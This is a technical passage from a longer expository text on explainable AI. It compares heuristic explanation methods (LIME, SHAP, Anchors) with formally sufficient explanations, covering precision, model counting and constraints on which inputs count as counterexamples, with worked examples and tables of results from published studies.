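Some of the work on formal explanations supports the distinction between anchors and LIME. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), Shih, Choi and Darwiche describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of a minimal sufficient explanation, and LIME as a simpler model learned from samples. Ignatiev and colleagues themselves write that it is not surprising for local explanations to fail over the whole feature space. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with linear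 explanations that must meet a different formal condition, matching the model's output exactly at the instance. It acknowledges that LIME was not designed to meet this condition and may violate it.

A linear model shows why the objection is reasonable. Suppose a model computes the score 5a + 2b + 2c − 3, where each feature lies between 0 and 1, and predicts "yes" if the score is at least 0. For a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, the score is 1 and the prediction is "yes". The weights 5, 2 and 2 describe this model exactly. But an explanation made up of the two features with the largest weights contains a and only one of the others, say b. With a fixed at 0 and b at 1, c can fall to 0, which lowers the score to −1 and changes the prediction to "no".

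The only minimal sufficient explanation is b and c, which leaves out the feature with the largest weight. A calculation for linear models in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) shows why. It starts from the lowest score the model can reach when every feature is free, which here is −3. Fixing a feature raises this minimum by the difference between its actual contribution and its worst possible contribution. The gain is 2 each for b and c, and 0 for a, which is already at its worst value. The gains must add up to at least 3, so b and c together are enough. Sufficiency depends on these gains, which a list of accurate weights does not show.

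The objection is weaker for Anchors because its developers informally promised that the other features "do not matter". Marques-Silva argues that if this were true, the rule would qualify as a sufficient explanation. A counterexample refutes that promise, but it contradicts the formal definition only if exceptions are more common than the threshold allows. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls an anchor "perfect" only if it has no exceptions.

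For LIME and SHAP, the usual reply to this objection is that people treat the top features as the reason for a prediction. Ignatiev questions how useful an explanation is to a decision maker if it applies only to a single instance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) answers the objection directly with models, like those in their earlier refutation, in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. Such a feature appears in no minimal explanation and in no minimal set of changes that flips the label. Huang and Marques-Silva cannot see what the scores could mean that would not mislead a decision maker.

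They also give some evidence of how often this happens outside constructed examples, by counting the instances in which an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a feature in some minimal explanation. This was true of 151 of the 768 possible instances (19.7%) in a published decision tree for diagnosing a disease, and 82 of 486 in another tree that judges whether a fruit is ripe. In five decision diagrams, a compact kind of classifier that they built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. The scores were exact Shapley values, so errors in SHAP's approximations cannot explain the results. But the models had only six to nine features, and the calculations treated every combination of feature values as equally likely.

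For one patient in the disease tree, age together with either of two other features is enough to determine the diagnosis. Those two features score 0.04 each, while a feature that appears in no minimal explanation scores −0.14. Someone who chose features by the largest absolute scores would pick the wrong ones.

The paper includes no user study of how people interpret such scores. The Anchors experiment with students gives indirect support. After seeing a single LIME explanation, the students got nearly a third of their confident predictions wrong because they applied the explanation to people it did not fit. This result does not establish that they believed the top features forced the label.

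The reply therefore applies to one way of using LIME and SHAP. Suppose a bank takes the top three features from a SHAP list and tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of them. The applicant could reasonably conclude that the model would refuse anyone with the same three values, and a solver could disprove this with a counterexample. If the bank presents the scores only as average influences on the output, the counterexample does not contradict its claim.

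### Later comparisons

Some errors in Anchors' rules can be found without a solver. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) generated anchors for every validation instance in several datasets, using boosted trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks. Every combination of dataset and model had pairs of rules that overlap but give different predictions. More accurate models tended to have fewer of these conflicts.

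The experiment measured conflicts rather than sufficiency, but two conflicting rules cannot both be sufficient if the combination of values where they overlap is an allowed input. The rules predict different labels for that input and the model gives it only one, so it is a counterexample to at least one of them. A rule that conflicts with no other rule may still have counterexamples.

Fernandes and Rocha compared Anchors with provably sufficient explanations for logistic regression models on ten datasets. The models have a reject option, which means they abstain when the score falls between two thresholds. An explanation of an abstention must keep the score between the thresholds, so it usually needs more features than an explanation of a "yes" or a "no". To apply Anchors, Fernandes and Rocha treated abstention as a third class.

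They measured the size of the explanations and the time needed to find them. They did not check whether Anchors' rules were sufficient, because they wanted to compare speed and length, and the logic-based methods guarantee sufficiency. On the *Sonar* dataset, which has 60 features, the smallest sufficient explanation of a classified instance averaged 42.3 features, while Anchors' rules averaged 2.7. Averages cannot settle individual cases, but the gap is so large that few if any of those rules can be sufficient. On a breast cancer dataset, the smallest sufficient explanation averaged 1.7 features and Anchors' rules averaged 2.1, so size alone does not show whether a rule is correct.

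On a credit card dataset, Anchors' rules for classified instances averaged only 0.19 features, so at least four in five were empty, with no conditions at all. An empty rule implies that the model gives the same output for every input. This is false for any model with more than one output, so the solver's test would label the rule incorrect. Fernandes and Rocha explain that the data are so unbalanced that the most common output exceeds the 95% threshold without any conditions. An empty rule can therefore meet the definition of an anchor even though it explains nothing about the instance.

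Imbalance cannot explain all the empty rules. In a task that separates handwritten threes from eights, every rule Anchors gave for an abstention was empty, although the model abstained on only 7.3% of the test images. Fernandes and Rocha attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in a space of 784 pixels. Anchors also took more than four minutes on average to explain a classified digit. The exact method took about 0.02 seconds, because for a linear model it only has to sort the features by their gains.

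An explanation labelled correct guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) calculated the lowest confidence the model can have on any input that fits a sufficient explanation. In their experiments with boosted trees, this minimum was often far below the model's confidence on the original instance. They then required explanations to guarantee a chosen level of confidence as well as the class, which made the explanations only slightly longer. They did not test LIME, Anchors or SHAP in this way.

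The pit viper's two correct explanations differ in the strength of their guarantees. For the viper itself, the reptile score exceeds the next highest score by 0.0827. The explanation that includes "tail" guarantees a lead of only 0.0092, the lead for a similar animal without venom. The explanation that includes "venomous" guarantees 0.0211. XPlainer would label both "correct", although the second guarantees a larger lead with the same number of features.

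## Precision: how often the prediction holds when the features are fixed

A rule with a counterexample may still hold for almost every input, and Anchors' formal definition allows rare exceptions. Testing Anchors by that definition requires measuring precision, the probability that the model repeats its prediction when the features in the rule stay fixed and the others vary according to the perturbation distribution D. A rule A is an anchor if its precision, prec(A), is at least the threshold τ. Bassan and colleagues define sufficiency in the same way for any set of features and any distribution. Requiring 100% precision is equivalent to strict sufficiency only if D gives every allowed input some probability. Otherwise, a rule can have 100% precision and still have a counterexample that D never produces.

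The same rule for the same model can therefore have high precision under one distribution and low precision under another. Much of the dispute about Anchors is over which distribution to use.

### The pit viper's rule by hand

Of the four conditions in Anchors' rule for the pit viper (no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins), only those on milk and fins affect the Zoo model. Five of the features it uses remain free: feathers, six legs, backbone, tail and venom. If "six legs" counts as a yes/no feature, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which the model sorts as follows:

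- Sixteen combinations include feathers. The bird score is then 0.2853, more than any other class can reach, so the label is "bird".
- Eight of the other sixteen have six legs, which raises the bug score to 0.1842 and makes the label "bug".
- Four of the remaining eight have no backbone, and the model labels them invertebrates with a score of 0.1088.
- The last four differ only in tail and venom. The model labels three of them reptiles and the one with neither feature an amphibian.

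The prediction is "reptile" in 3 of the 32 combinations, a precision of 9.4%. By this measure, the rule fails far more often than it holds, and the toad is one of many exceptions. Both of the viper's minimal sufficient explanations have a precision of 100%.

The figure of 9.4% treats all 32 combinations as equally likely, although half of the feathered ones have six legs. Suppose instead that the five features vary independently, and that 20% of animals have feathers, 10% have six legs, 80% have a backbone, 75% have a tail and 10% are venomous. The precision is then

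0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.9) ≈ 0.45.

These made-up frequencies raise the precision almost fivefold, with the same rule and model. It is still far below 95%, and some of the failures are real animals. A sparrow, for example, has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, and the model labels it a bird.

Fixing one more feature can lower precision, although it never undoes strict sufficiency. For example, the model labels a venomous animal with no tail that otherwise resembles the viper a reptile. With feathers, milk, backbone, fins and legs fixed, three of the four combinations of tail and venom keep that label, so the precision is 75%. Fixing "no tail" as well leaves only venom free, and the model labels an animal with neither feature an amphibian, so the precision drops to 50%. Checking the removal of one feature at a time therefore no longer proves that an explanation is minimal, because removing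 any single feature may take the precision below the threshold while removing two together keeps it above.

### What Anchors guarantees

Anchors can only query the model, so it has to estimate precision from samples, and it has many candidate rules to compare. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate rule is a machine. Each play draws one altered input that satisfies the rule and queries the model, and the result is 1 if the model repeats its prediction and 0 otherwise. A rule's precision is the average result of its machine.

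An existing algorithm called KL-LUCB decides which rules to sample. It keeps an estimate and a confidence interval for every candidate, and works like this when it has to pick one rule:

1. Find the candidate with the highest estimate, and the rival whose interval reaches highest.
2. Draw one altered input for each of the two, query the model and update their intervals.
3. Repeat until the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε.

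With ε at 0.1, as in the published experiments, the chosen rule probably has a precision within 0.1 of the best candidate's. Anchors then has to decide whether this rule reaches τ, which is 0.95. If the rule's interval includes 0.95, Anchors keeps sampling until the whole interval lies above or below it. The full method keeps ten candidates per round instead of one, but the principle is the same. The guarantee it aims for is

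P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05.

The two 95% figures mean different things. The threshold τ is the minimum share of altered inputs on which the prediction must hold. Anchors estimates that share from a sample, so it may accept a rule that falls short of τ, and the confidence level 1 − δ accounts for this risk.

This guarantee applies only to inputs drawn from D. For tabular data, those inputs are random rows overwritten with the values in the rule. Overwriting preserves the correlations among the free features but breaks those between free and fixed features. For example, if a rule fixes "husband" and the random row describes a woman, the resulting row lists her as a husband. D therefore differs from both the population of real people who satisfy the rule and a uniform distribution over all combinations of feature values. Dasgupta and colleagues, by contrast, define precision over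 real inputs that satisfy the rule.

The guarantee also does not specify which inputs are the exceptions. If 4% of the altered inputs describe self-employed people and the rule fails for all of them, its precision can still be 96%. A self-employed person would learn nothing about their own case from that figure.

Anchors also doesn't guarantee a short rule. Suppose a model predicts "yes" when exactly one of two yes/no features is "yes", and ignores 98 other features. If all combinations are equally likely, fixing any single feature leaves the precision at 50%, so the first round of the search can't distinguish the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, point out that for some models two features are enough on average, yet Anchors' greedy search returns a rule with a large share of all the features.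 They present an algorithm that, like Anchors, only queries the model, but has proven bounds on both length and precision. For most instances, the size of its explanations depends on how many features the model's predictions need on average, not on the total number of features. The proof assumes yes/no features and equally likely inputs.

Sampling can also take very long if two candidates have almost the same precision. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a larger tolerance, a larger δ or a limit on the number of samples. The first two weaken the guarantee, and a limit can end the sampling before the intervals support a decision.

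In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues generated rules for three models on each of three datasets, *adult*, *lending* and *recidivism*, and tested them on real rows not used in the search. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and was at least 95% in seven of the nine cases. LIME's explanations, applied to every test row, had an average precision between 65.7% and 81.0%. Anchors therefore roughly met its precision target on inputs like those in the data. But individual rules may do much worse than the average, and real rows cover only a small part of the feature space.

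### Counting the exceptions

A SAT solver can stop at the first solution of a formula, whereas a model counter determines how many solutions there are. (In this name, "model" is the logician's word for a set of values that satisfies a formula, and has nothing to do with machine learning.) In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, used this to calculate the precision of Anchors' rules. They combine three parts into one formula, P: an encoding of the classifier, the conditions of the rule, and a description of the allowed inputs. The precision is then a ratio of two counts:

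precision = #(P and the original prediction) / #(P),

where # stands for the number of solutions. For the pit viper's rule, the counter would find 3 solutions for the top of the fraction and 32 for the bottom.

The experiment used binarized neural networks, one for each of the three datasets from the Anchors paper. Each network had three internal blocks and an output block, with about 25 neurons per layer. Their accuracy was 82% on *adult*, 83% on *lending* and 63% on *recidivism*, similar to boosted trees. Even for networks this small, the formulas had between 21,000 and 75,000 variables and exact counting was not feasible, so Narodytska and colleagues used ApproxMC3, an approximate counter. It adds random constraints that divide the solutions into parts of roughly equal size, counts the solutions in one small part with a SAT solver, and scales up that count to estimate the total.

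They ran Anchors with its usual threshold of 0.95 on 300 randomly chosen test inputs per dataset, and compared its own estimate of each rule's precision with the result of counting. They did this once over all combinations of feature values, and once over only those that differ from the instance in at most half of the features outside the rule. Ignatiev gives the averages:

| Dataset | Anchors' estimate | Counted over all inputs | Counted near the instance |
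|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| lending | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

None of the counted averages reaches 0.95. On *adult*, a third of the combinations that satisfy an average rule get a different prediction. For boosted trees, the solver found counterexamples to most of Anchors' rules for *adult* and nearly all of those for *recidivism*, but a counterexample doesn't show how often a rule fails. The counted averages come from networks, so they can't be combined directly with the results for trees. If the trees behave like the networks, however, many of those rules fail often, not just in rare cases.

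The published numbers vary slightly, but not enough to affect the conclusions. Over all inputs, Ignatiev's 2020 averages imply gaps of 0.32, 0.12 and 0.24, while the 2019 paper reports 0.34, 0.13 and 0.25. Near the instance, the 2019 gaps are 0.20, 0.08 and 0.21, again one or two hundredths larger than the table implies. Ignatiev also gives gaps of 0.25 for *adult* and 0.1 for *lending* in the text, which are roughly the averages of the two settings.

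The theoretical error of the counter is more serious. With the settings in this study, ApproxMC3 guarantees only that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, with a probability of at least 80%. Precision is a ratio of two counts, so the errors can multiply to a factor of 3.24. A result of 0.67 is then compatible with any true precision from 0.21 to 1, so the guarantee alone can't support a conclusion about Anchors. In practice the counter is much more accurate. Earlier tests found an error of about 0.037, and Narodytska and colleagues saw similar accuracy in preliminary experiments with ratios. An error that small can't explain any of the average gaps in the table. This is good empirical evidence, but it is weaker than the solver's proof that a rule has a counterexample.

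The second setting also counts inputs as "near the instance" when they differ from it in several features. If ten yes/no features are free, 638 of the 1,024 combinations differ from the instance in at most five of them, and 462 of those 638 differ in four or five. The improvement on *adult* from 0.67 to 0.81 shows that Anchors' rules hold more often closer to the instance, but the experiment does not measure how often they hold when only one or two features change.

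### Wrong estimates or a different distribution

Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' estimates are unrealistically high on several datasets. However, their counts weight every combination of feature values equally, whereas Anchors samples from the data. On *adult*, a husband who has never married counts as much as one who is married. Anchors' guarantee does not cover this uniform distribution, so its estimate of 0.99 could be accurate for the distribution it samples from, while the counted value of 0.67 is accurate for the uniform one. The gap in the table therefore combines any error in the estimates with the effect of changing the distribution.

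Counting itself does not produce the gap, since Anchors would presumably have reported lower values too if it had drawn its samples evenly from all combinations. Narodytska and colleagues note that random sampling could measure the precision efficiently when all combinations are allowed, and that they chose a counter because it also handles restrictions on the inputs.

In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment that helps separate the two effects. Precision can be computed exactly and quickly for a single decision tree because every input follows exactly one path. The number of inputs on a path is the product of the numbers of values that each free feature can take on it, or zero if a fixed feature rules the path out. In their example, features 1 and 2 have four possible values each, and only feature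 3 is fixed. The three paths that lead to the original prediction contain 3, 3 and 9 inputs, and one path to the other class contains a single input, so the precision is 15/16, or 93.75%. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), a longer treatment, extends the approach to naive Bayes classifiers and some classifiers represented as graphs.

Izza and colleagues trained trees on public datasets and explained up to 500 training instances from each. They ran Anchors twice, first with the original training data and then with data sampled uniformly from the feature space. Both times, they measured precision with all combinations of feature values equally likely. The first run therefore has the same mismatch as the counting study, while in the second run Anchors samples from the same distribution used to measure precision. The table also includes the smallest sets of features with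 a precision of at least 95%, which they computed from the tree with an SMT solver. Each cell gives the average number of features, followed by the average precision.

| Dataset | Anchors, original data | Anchors, uniform data | Smallest set with at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 7.0; 76.8% | 10.0; 93.7% | 6.2; 98.4% |
| dermatology | 4.8; 32.9% | 13.1; 87.2% | 4.1; 99.7% |
| kr-vs-kp | 7.9; 69.4% | 3.6; 97.3% | 3.9; 98.1% |
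| letter | 13.2; 71.3% | 13.7; 66.3% | 8.0; 99.6% |
| soybean | 8.6; 33.6% | 19.2; 75.0% | 6.4; 99.8% |
| spambase | 6.3; 63.3% | 28.0; 65.3% | 3.7; 96.1% |
| texture | 16.5; 32.2% | 17.5; 31.6% | 5.4; 99.3% |

On *adult*, the only dataset that also appears in the counting study, uniform data raised the average precision from 76.8% to 93.7%, so the change of distribution caused nearly all of the shortfall below 95%. It probably also caused much of the gap on *adult* in the counting study, although the models there were neural networks. Precision also rose sharply on *dermatology*, *soybean* and the chess dataset *kr-vs-kp*. On the first two, Anchors needed more than twice as many features to achieve this, and its precision was still well below its threshold.

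The objection does not explain Anchors' low precision on the other three datasets. With uniform data, precision hardly changed on *spambase* and *texture*, and fell by five points on *letter*. Bad luck in sampling can't explain results this low, because a rule that holds on 32% of inputs would pass ten random samples in a row only about once in 90,000 attempts. Either Anchors returned rules that had never met its threshold, or it tested them on a different distribution from the data it was given. Izza and colleagues observe that the implementation can generate samples that don't belong to the input distribution. Another possible cause is that Anchors divides continuous features into ranges, while their formula for precision fixes each feature at an exact value. The experiment does not distinguish between these causes, so the low figures are evidence against the software as people use it,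 not against the bandit guarantee.

Anchors' rules were also much longer than necessary. On *spambase* with uniform data, they used 28 features on average to reach 65.3% precision, although fewer than four features are enough for 96.1%. Depending on the dataset and the run, 17% to 86% of the features in the rules were ones the tree had not tested for the instance being explained. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the exact method reads the tree, while Anchors can only query it, but it does show that precise explanations of these predictions don't have to be long.

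In Izza and colleagues' results, accepting a precision of 95% instead of 100% shrinks the smallest explanations from 7.4 features to 3.7 on *spambase*, but by less than one feature on the other six datasets. A faster method, which removes features one at a time, never took more than about 0.01 seconds on average. It isn't guaranteed to find a minimal set, as the example of the tailless animal illustrates, but at least 96% of its results on every dataset were minimal.

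### When the estimates are sound

The statistics behind Anchors are not in doubt. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, analyse a simplified version for text that examines every possible rule instead of searching step by step. Each sample keeps the words in the rule and replaces every other word with a placeholder with probability 1/2. They prove that if a document has b words and the method draws n samples per rule, then the estimates for all rules are within t of the true precision at the same time, with a probability of at least

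1 − 2^(b+1) · e^(−2nt²).

For a 20-word document, about 3,500 samples per rule are enough to estimate every rule's precision to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. This holds for any classifier, however complex, because the result concerns only the sampling.

Accurate estimates also lead to the right rule if that rule is clearly better than its rivals. For the usual threshold of 0.95, Lopardo and colleagues require the best rule to have a precision of at least 0.9875, other qualifying rules of the same length to have at most 0.9625, and the estimates to be off by less than 0.0125. Applying a slightly stricter threshold to the estimates then selects the same rule as exact precision would. When many rules do equally well, which is common for confident predictions, the official implementation may return any of them.

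Lopardo and colleagues prove that their simplified version of Anchors never includes a word the classifier ignores, as long as it uses exact precision values and picks the most precise of the shortest qualifying rules. The proof doesn't apply when the method estimates precision from samples, and the official implementation sometimes includes such words. For linear text classifiers, they find that Anchors tends to pick the words that contribute most to the prediction, after weighting for how rare each word is.

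Even an accurate precision estimate can be misleading. Lopardo and colleagues consider a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly returns both words. But if a review contains "good" once and "very" five times, and the rule fixes only "good", the label changes only when the sampling removes all five copies of "very", which has a probability of 1/32. The precision of "good" alone is therefore 96.9%, so it qualifies as an anchor and Anchors leaves "very" out of the explanation. With four copies, the precision would be 93.75%, and the explanation would include both words. The official implementation behaved this way in repeated runs. "Good" alone is still not sufficient, because any review that contains "good" without "very" is a counterexample.

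The cause is the distribution, which almost never produces a review without "very". One remedy is to use a distribution closer to the inputs that the model will meet. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, fit a probabilistic model to the data and use it to work out how likely each combination of the free features is, given the fixed ones. Unlike Anchors' overwritten rows, this keeps the correlations between fixed and free features. Exact precision is hard to compute even for simple distributions, so they maximise the classifier's average output instead. If the classifier says "yes" whenever its output is at least T, then

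precision > (average output − T) / (U − T),

where U is the highest output possible with those features fixed. An average output of 0.9, with T = 0.5 and U = 1, guarantees a precision above 80%. Wang and colleagues report more accurate guarantees than Anchors gives, but these too depend on how well the fitted distribution matches reality.

Even when the distribution is right, high precision may reveal little about a complex model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it, by a standard measure from learning theory. They prove that anchors are not informative about decision trees of unlimited size but are informative about trees of small depth. For example, a large enough tree can satisfy a rule with 99% precision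 and still assign any labels to a given list of inputs, by confining the exceptions to tiny regions around those inputs. A shallow tree can't create so many small regions, so the same 99% precision restricts its labels on the other inputs much more.

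## Which inputs should count as counterexamples

A solver ignores how likely an input is, but its verdict still depends on which inputs it may search. In their tests of LIME and Anchors on boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues allowed every combination of feature values. Other researchers allow only combinations that obey known rules, or only inputs that resemble the data. (For images, many allow only a small neighbourhood of the given input.)

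In the three-tree model of Yu and colleagues, the prediction for the salesman from the *adult* data has only one minimal explanation over the whole feature space: a high-school education, a job in sales, "husband" and "married". Suppose a heuristic method returns the first three and leaves out "married". The solver can then return an unmarried husband as a counterexample. His score is −0.3850 − 0.2549 − 0.0128 = −0.6527, so the prediction switches to the lower income and the explanation is incorrect. But no unmarried husband exists, and if the query also contains the rule that husbands are married, the solver finds no counterexample and the same three features suffice.

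Excluding inputs can only make it easier for an explanation to pass the sufficiency check, so the dispute is about which counterexamples to accept and how short a correct explanation can be.

### The case for every combination

The main argument for allowing counterexamples from the whole feature space is that it requires no assumptions about which inputs occur in practice. A sufficient explanation then holds for any input the model might receive, including data-entry mistakes. If a clerk enters "husband" and "never married" in the same row, the model will still label that row.

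This choice also keeps explanations to features that the model uses. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show that explanations can include features the model ignores when rules limit which inputs are possible. In one of their examples, with feature names added here, a model outputs 1 for everyone who is not pregnant, and the rule is that only women can be pregnant. For a man, "not pregnant" is a sufficient explanation. "Male" is also sufficient, even though the model does not use sex, because the rule excludes pregnant men as counterexamples.

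In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model has three yes/no features and outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. For the input (1, 1, 0), the only minimal explanation over the whole feature space consists of the first two features. But if inputs must obey the rule that the first two features are 1 whenever the third is 0, the third feature alone becomes a minimal explanation of the output 1, even though its value of 0 counts against that output.

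Rules can also increase the number of explanations. Cooper and Amgoud describe a model that uses only its last feature, together with a rule that this feature is 1 exactly when enough of the others are. If there are eleven features and at least five of the others must be 1, an input of all ones has 253 minimal explanations, and 252 of them leave out the feature the model uses.

Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping an explanation only if no other sufficient explanation covers all the same allowed inputs and more. For example, "male" is dropped in favor of "not pregnant", which covers all men as well as women who are not pregnant. This removes the superfluous explanations in their examples, but finding such an explanation is computationally much harder.

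Researchers who use Shapley values have a similar dispute about how to fill in missing features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for filling them in independently of the known features. Otherwise, a feature that the model ignores can get credit because it correlates with one that the model uses. Sarpong and Commey write that Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management, objecting that independent values test the model on inputs that never occur in the data and give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application.

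That seems right for sufficiency too. An engineer looking for faults in a model has reason to allow every combination of feature values, but a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant has little reason to lengthen the explanation to cover impossible combinations such as unmarried husbands.

### The case for rules, and for inputs like the data

Some rules about which inputs are possible hold by definition. For example, anyone over 40 is also over 30, so a solver that treats the two conditions as independent can produce an impossible counterexample. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) studies trees whose conditions depend on one another, as they usually do when the data contain numerical or categorical features. Ignatiev and colleagues had already excluded one kind of impossible input by requiring every categorical feature to have exactly one value. Other rules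 must come from an expert, and *Theories*, part of the documentation for the PyXAI software library, describes how to include both kinds of rule when calculating an explanation.

An explanation also need not repeat what such rules already guarantee. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that decides which students get an interview, based on their enrolment in four courses: L, K, P and A. Over the whole feature space, the only explanation for one student is that she took P and A but not L. But P is a prerequisite for A, so "took A but not L" is enough. The solver's answer is still exact, and anyone who doubts it can read the rules and reject one.

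Nobody can write such rules for photographs. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, consider a decision tree that labels small images as "0" or "1". A set of pixels may force the label on every image of these two digits and still fail the check, because the solver can fill the remaining pixels with part of a cat. They therefore add a second model π, which outputs 1 for inputs that belong to the intended context and 0 for all others. A set S is then sufficient if

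π(z) = 1 implies f(z) = f(x), for every z that has the same values as x on S.

The best argument for counting only inputs that resemble the data is that training does nothing to ensure that a model labels other inputs sensibly. Those labels therefore reveal little about the decisions people want to understand.

π is hard to find. Recognising whether an image shows a digit at all can be harder than telling a 0 from a 1, and trained detectors only approximate the intended context. If π wrongly rejects a real counterexample, the solver will miss it. The detector also makes the check harder. Finding a minimal explanation for a decision tree takes polynomial time, but Amir and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard when the solver must account for an expressive detector such as a neural network.

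Searching only the rows of a dataset takes less computation. Bassan and colleagues define an "empirical distribution", in which an input's probability is its frequency in the data, so any input that isn't in the data has a probability of zero. Cooper and Amgoud show that working from a sample greatly reduces the computation needed but can make explanations inconsistent with one another. For example, rules for two different classes can both pass if no row satisfies both, even though a new input might.

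### Mining rules from data

Yu and colleagues extract rules from the training data automatically. They delete the class column, choose one value of one feature, and treat it as the class to predict. A MaxSAT solver, which meets all the required constraints and as many optional ones as possible, then finds short if-then rules that predict this value without exception in the data. They repeat this for every value of every feature.

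From six rows of the *adult* dataset, the program learns "if husband, then married" and "if married and male, then husband". Each rule excludes a combination of values, and several if-then rules can exclude the same combination. "If married and not a husband, then female" excludes the same combination as the second rule, so the program keeps only one of them.

The rules then become extra constraints in the solver query, so a counterexample must obey all of them.

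Yu and colleagues mined rules from four fifths of each dataset and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this for all five splits. On average, 99.08% of the unseen rows satisfied a given rule. The averages by rule length, from one to five conditions, ranged from 99.06% to 99.35%. Mining produced about 2,100 rules per dataset and took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 datasets.

### Results with and without the rules

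The 62 datasets came from 24 public sources. Yu and colleagues divided numerical features into four, five or six ranges, so many of the 62 are versions of the same data. They trained decision lists, boosted trees and binarized networks, with average test accuracies between 76% and 80%, and ran LIME, SHAP and Anchors with their default settings.

The table shows the average percentage of sufficient explanations, first without the mined rules and then with them. Redundant explanations count as sufficient here.

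| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.06 → 31.06 | 38.26 → 60.63 | 8.2 → 47.88 |
| SHAP | 49.47 → 91.72 | 72.89 → 93.75 | 58.89 → 95.0 |
| Anchors | 24.03 → 73.85 | 13.85 → 73.0 | 6.57 → 70.1 |

The rules change the assessment of Anchors most. For boosted trees, the share of incorrect explanations fell from 86.15% to 27%, so more than two thirds of the refutations had depended entirely on inputs that the rules exclude. The proportion was similar for the other two model types. This seriously qualifies the 2019 results, which allowed such inputs.

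Even when counterexamples had to obey every mined rule, between 26% and 30% of Anchors' explanations still had one. For LIME, the figure was 39% for boosted trees, 52% for binarized networks and 69% for decision lists. SHAP did much better, with 5% to 8%, but its explanations counted every feature with a favourable weight, and the resulting long lists may have helped.

Most of the sufficient explanations from all three methods included features they didn't need. The rules increased this excess by shortening the minimal explanations used for comparison. For boosted trees on *adult*, the smallest explanations averaged 5.0 features without rules and 2.8 with them. For binarized networks on the same data, the average fell from 7.5 to 3.0.

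The rules had the opposite effect on contrastive explanations, which name features that can change the prediction. For boosted trees on *adult*, the smallest contrastive explanations averaged 1.1 features without rules and 2.1 with them. Without rules, changing one feature was usually enough to flip a prediction, but the changed input often violated a rule. For example, if a husband's marital status changes to unmarried, the feature that lists him as a husband must change too.

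### The pit viper with impossible animals excluded

Excluding impossible animals can't make Anchors' explanation of the pit viper sufficient, because one counterexample is the toad, a real animal in the data. But it does raise the explanation's precision, which is 3 out of 32 (9.4%) when every combination of features counts. Eight of the 32 combinations have both six legs and a backbone, which no animal has. The model labels none of these a reptile, so excluding them raises the precision to 3 out of 24 (12.5%). Excluding another eight, which have feathers but no backbone, raises it to 3 out of 16 (18.8%).

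Adding more rules can't raise the precision much further. A sparrow, a ladybird, a clam and the toad have no hair, milk, teeth or fins, and the model labels them a bird, a bug, an invertebrate and an amphibian. True rules must allow all four of these combinations, and at most three others get the label "reptile". If every allowed combination counts equally, the precision can't exceed 3/7, or about 43%.

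The rule about legs also shortens the correct explanation. XPlainer's six features for the viper include "backbone" and "no legs". If animals with a backbone never have six legs, "backbone" already determines the result of the model's only test on legs, so the other five features suffice without "no legs".

### Rules that exclude real people

If a true rule is missing, an impossible input can refute a good explanation, while a false rule can make the solver miss a real counterexample and accept a bad explanation.

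One of the rules mined from the six *adult* rows could exclude a real counterexample. "If married and male, then husband" has no exceptions in those rows, but a census could list a married man who lives with his parents as their child. The model's third tree tests for this value, "own-child". If such a man has a high-school education and works in sales, the trees give him 0.1063 + 0.0707 − 0.3483 = −0.1713, and the model predicts the lower income. With the mined rule in the query, the solver can't find him, so "high-school education, sales, married and male" counts as sufficient for the higher income.

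Mining is most likely to fail for rare cases. If one person in 1,000 has a certain combination of features, a random sample of 800 rows contains no such person about 45% of the time, and a mined rule may then exclude the combination. Testing the rule on 200 more rows would probably not expose the error, because 82% of samples that size contain no such person either. An auditor checking how a model treats small groups may care most about the people these rules exclude.

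The 99% accuracy figure also applies to each rule separately, not to all the rules together. Yu and colleagues tested explanations using nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, each with up to five conditions. If unseen rows break each rule a little under 1% of the time, an average unseen row breaks more than a dozen rules. This rough calculation does not show how many rows the rules exclude together, because the violations may be concentrated in a few unusual rows. But the share could be much higher than 1%, and some of the counterexamples that disappeared in the experiment may have been realistic.

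Yu and colleagues provide a partial safeguard, which finds the rules that an explanation depends on:

1. Check the explanation without any rules. If it is sufficient, it depends on none of them.
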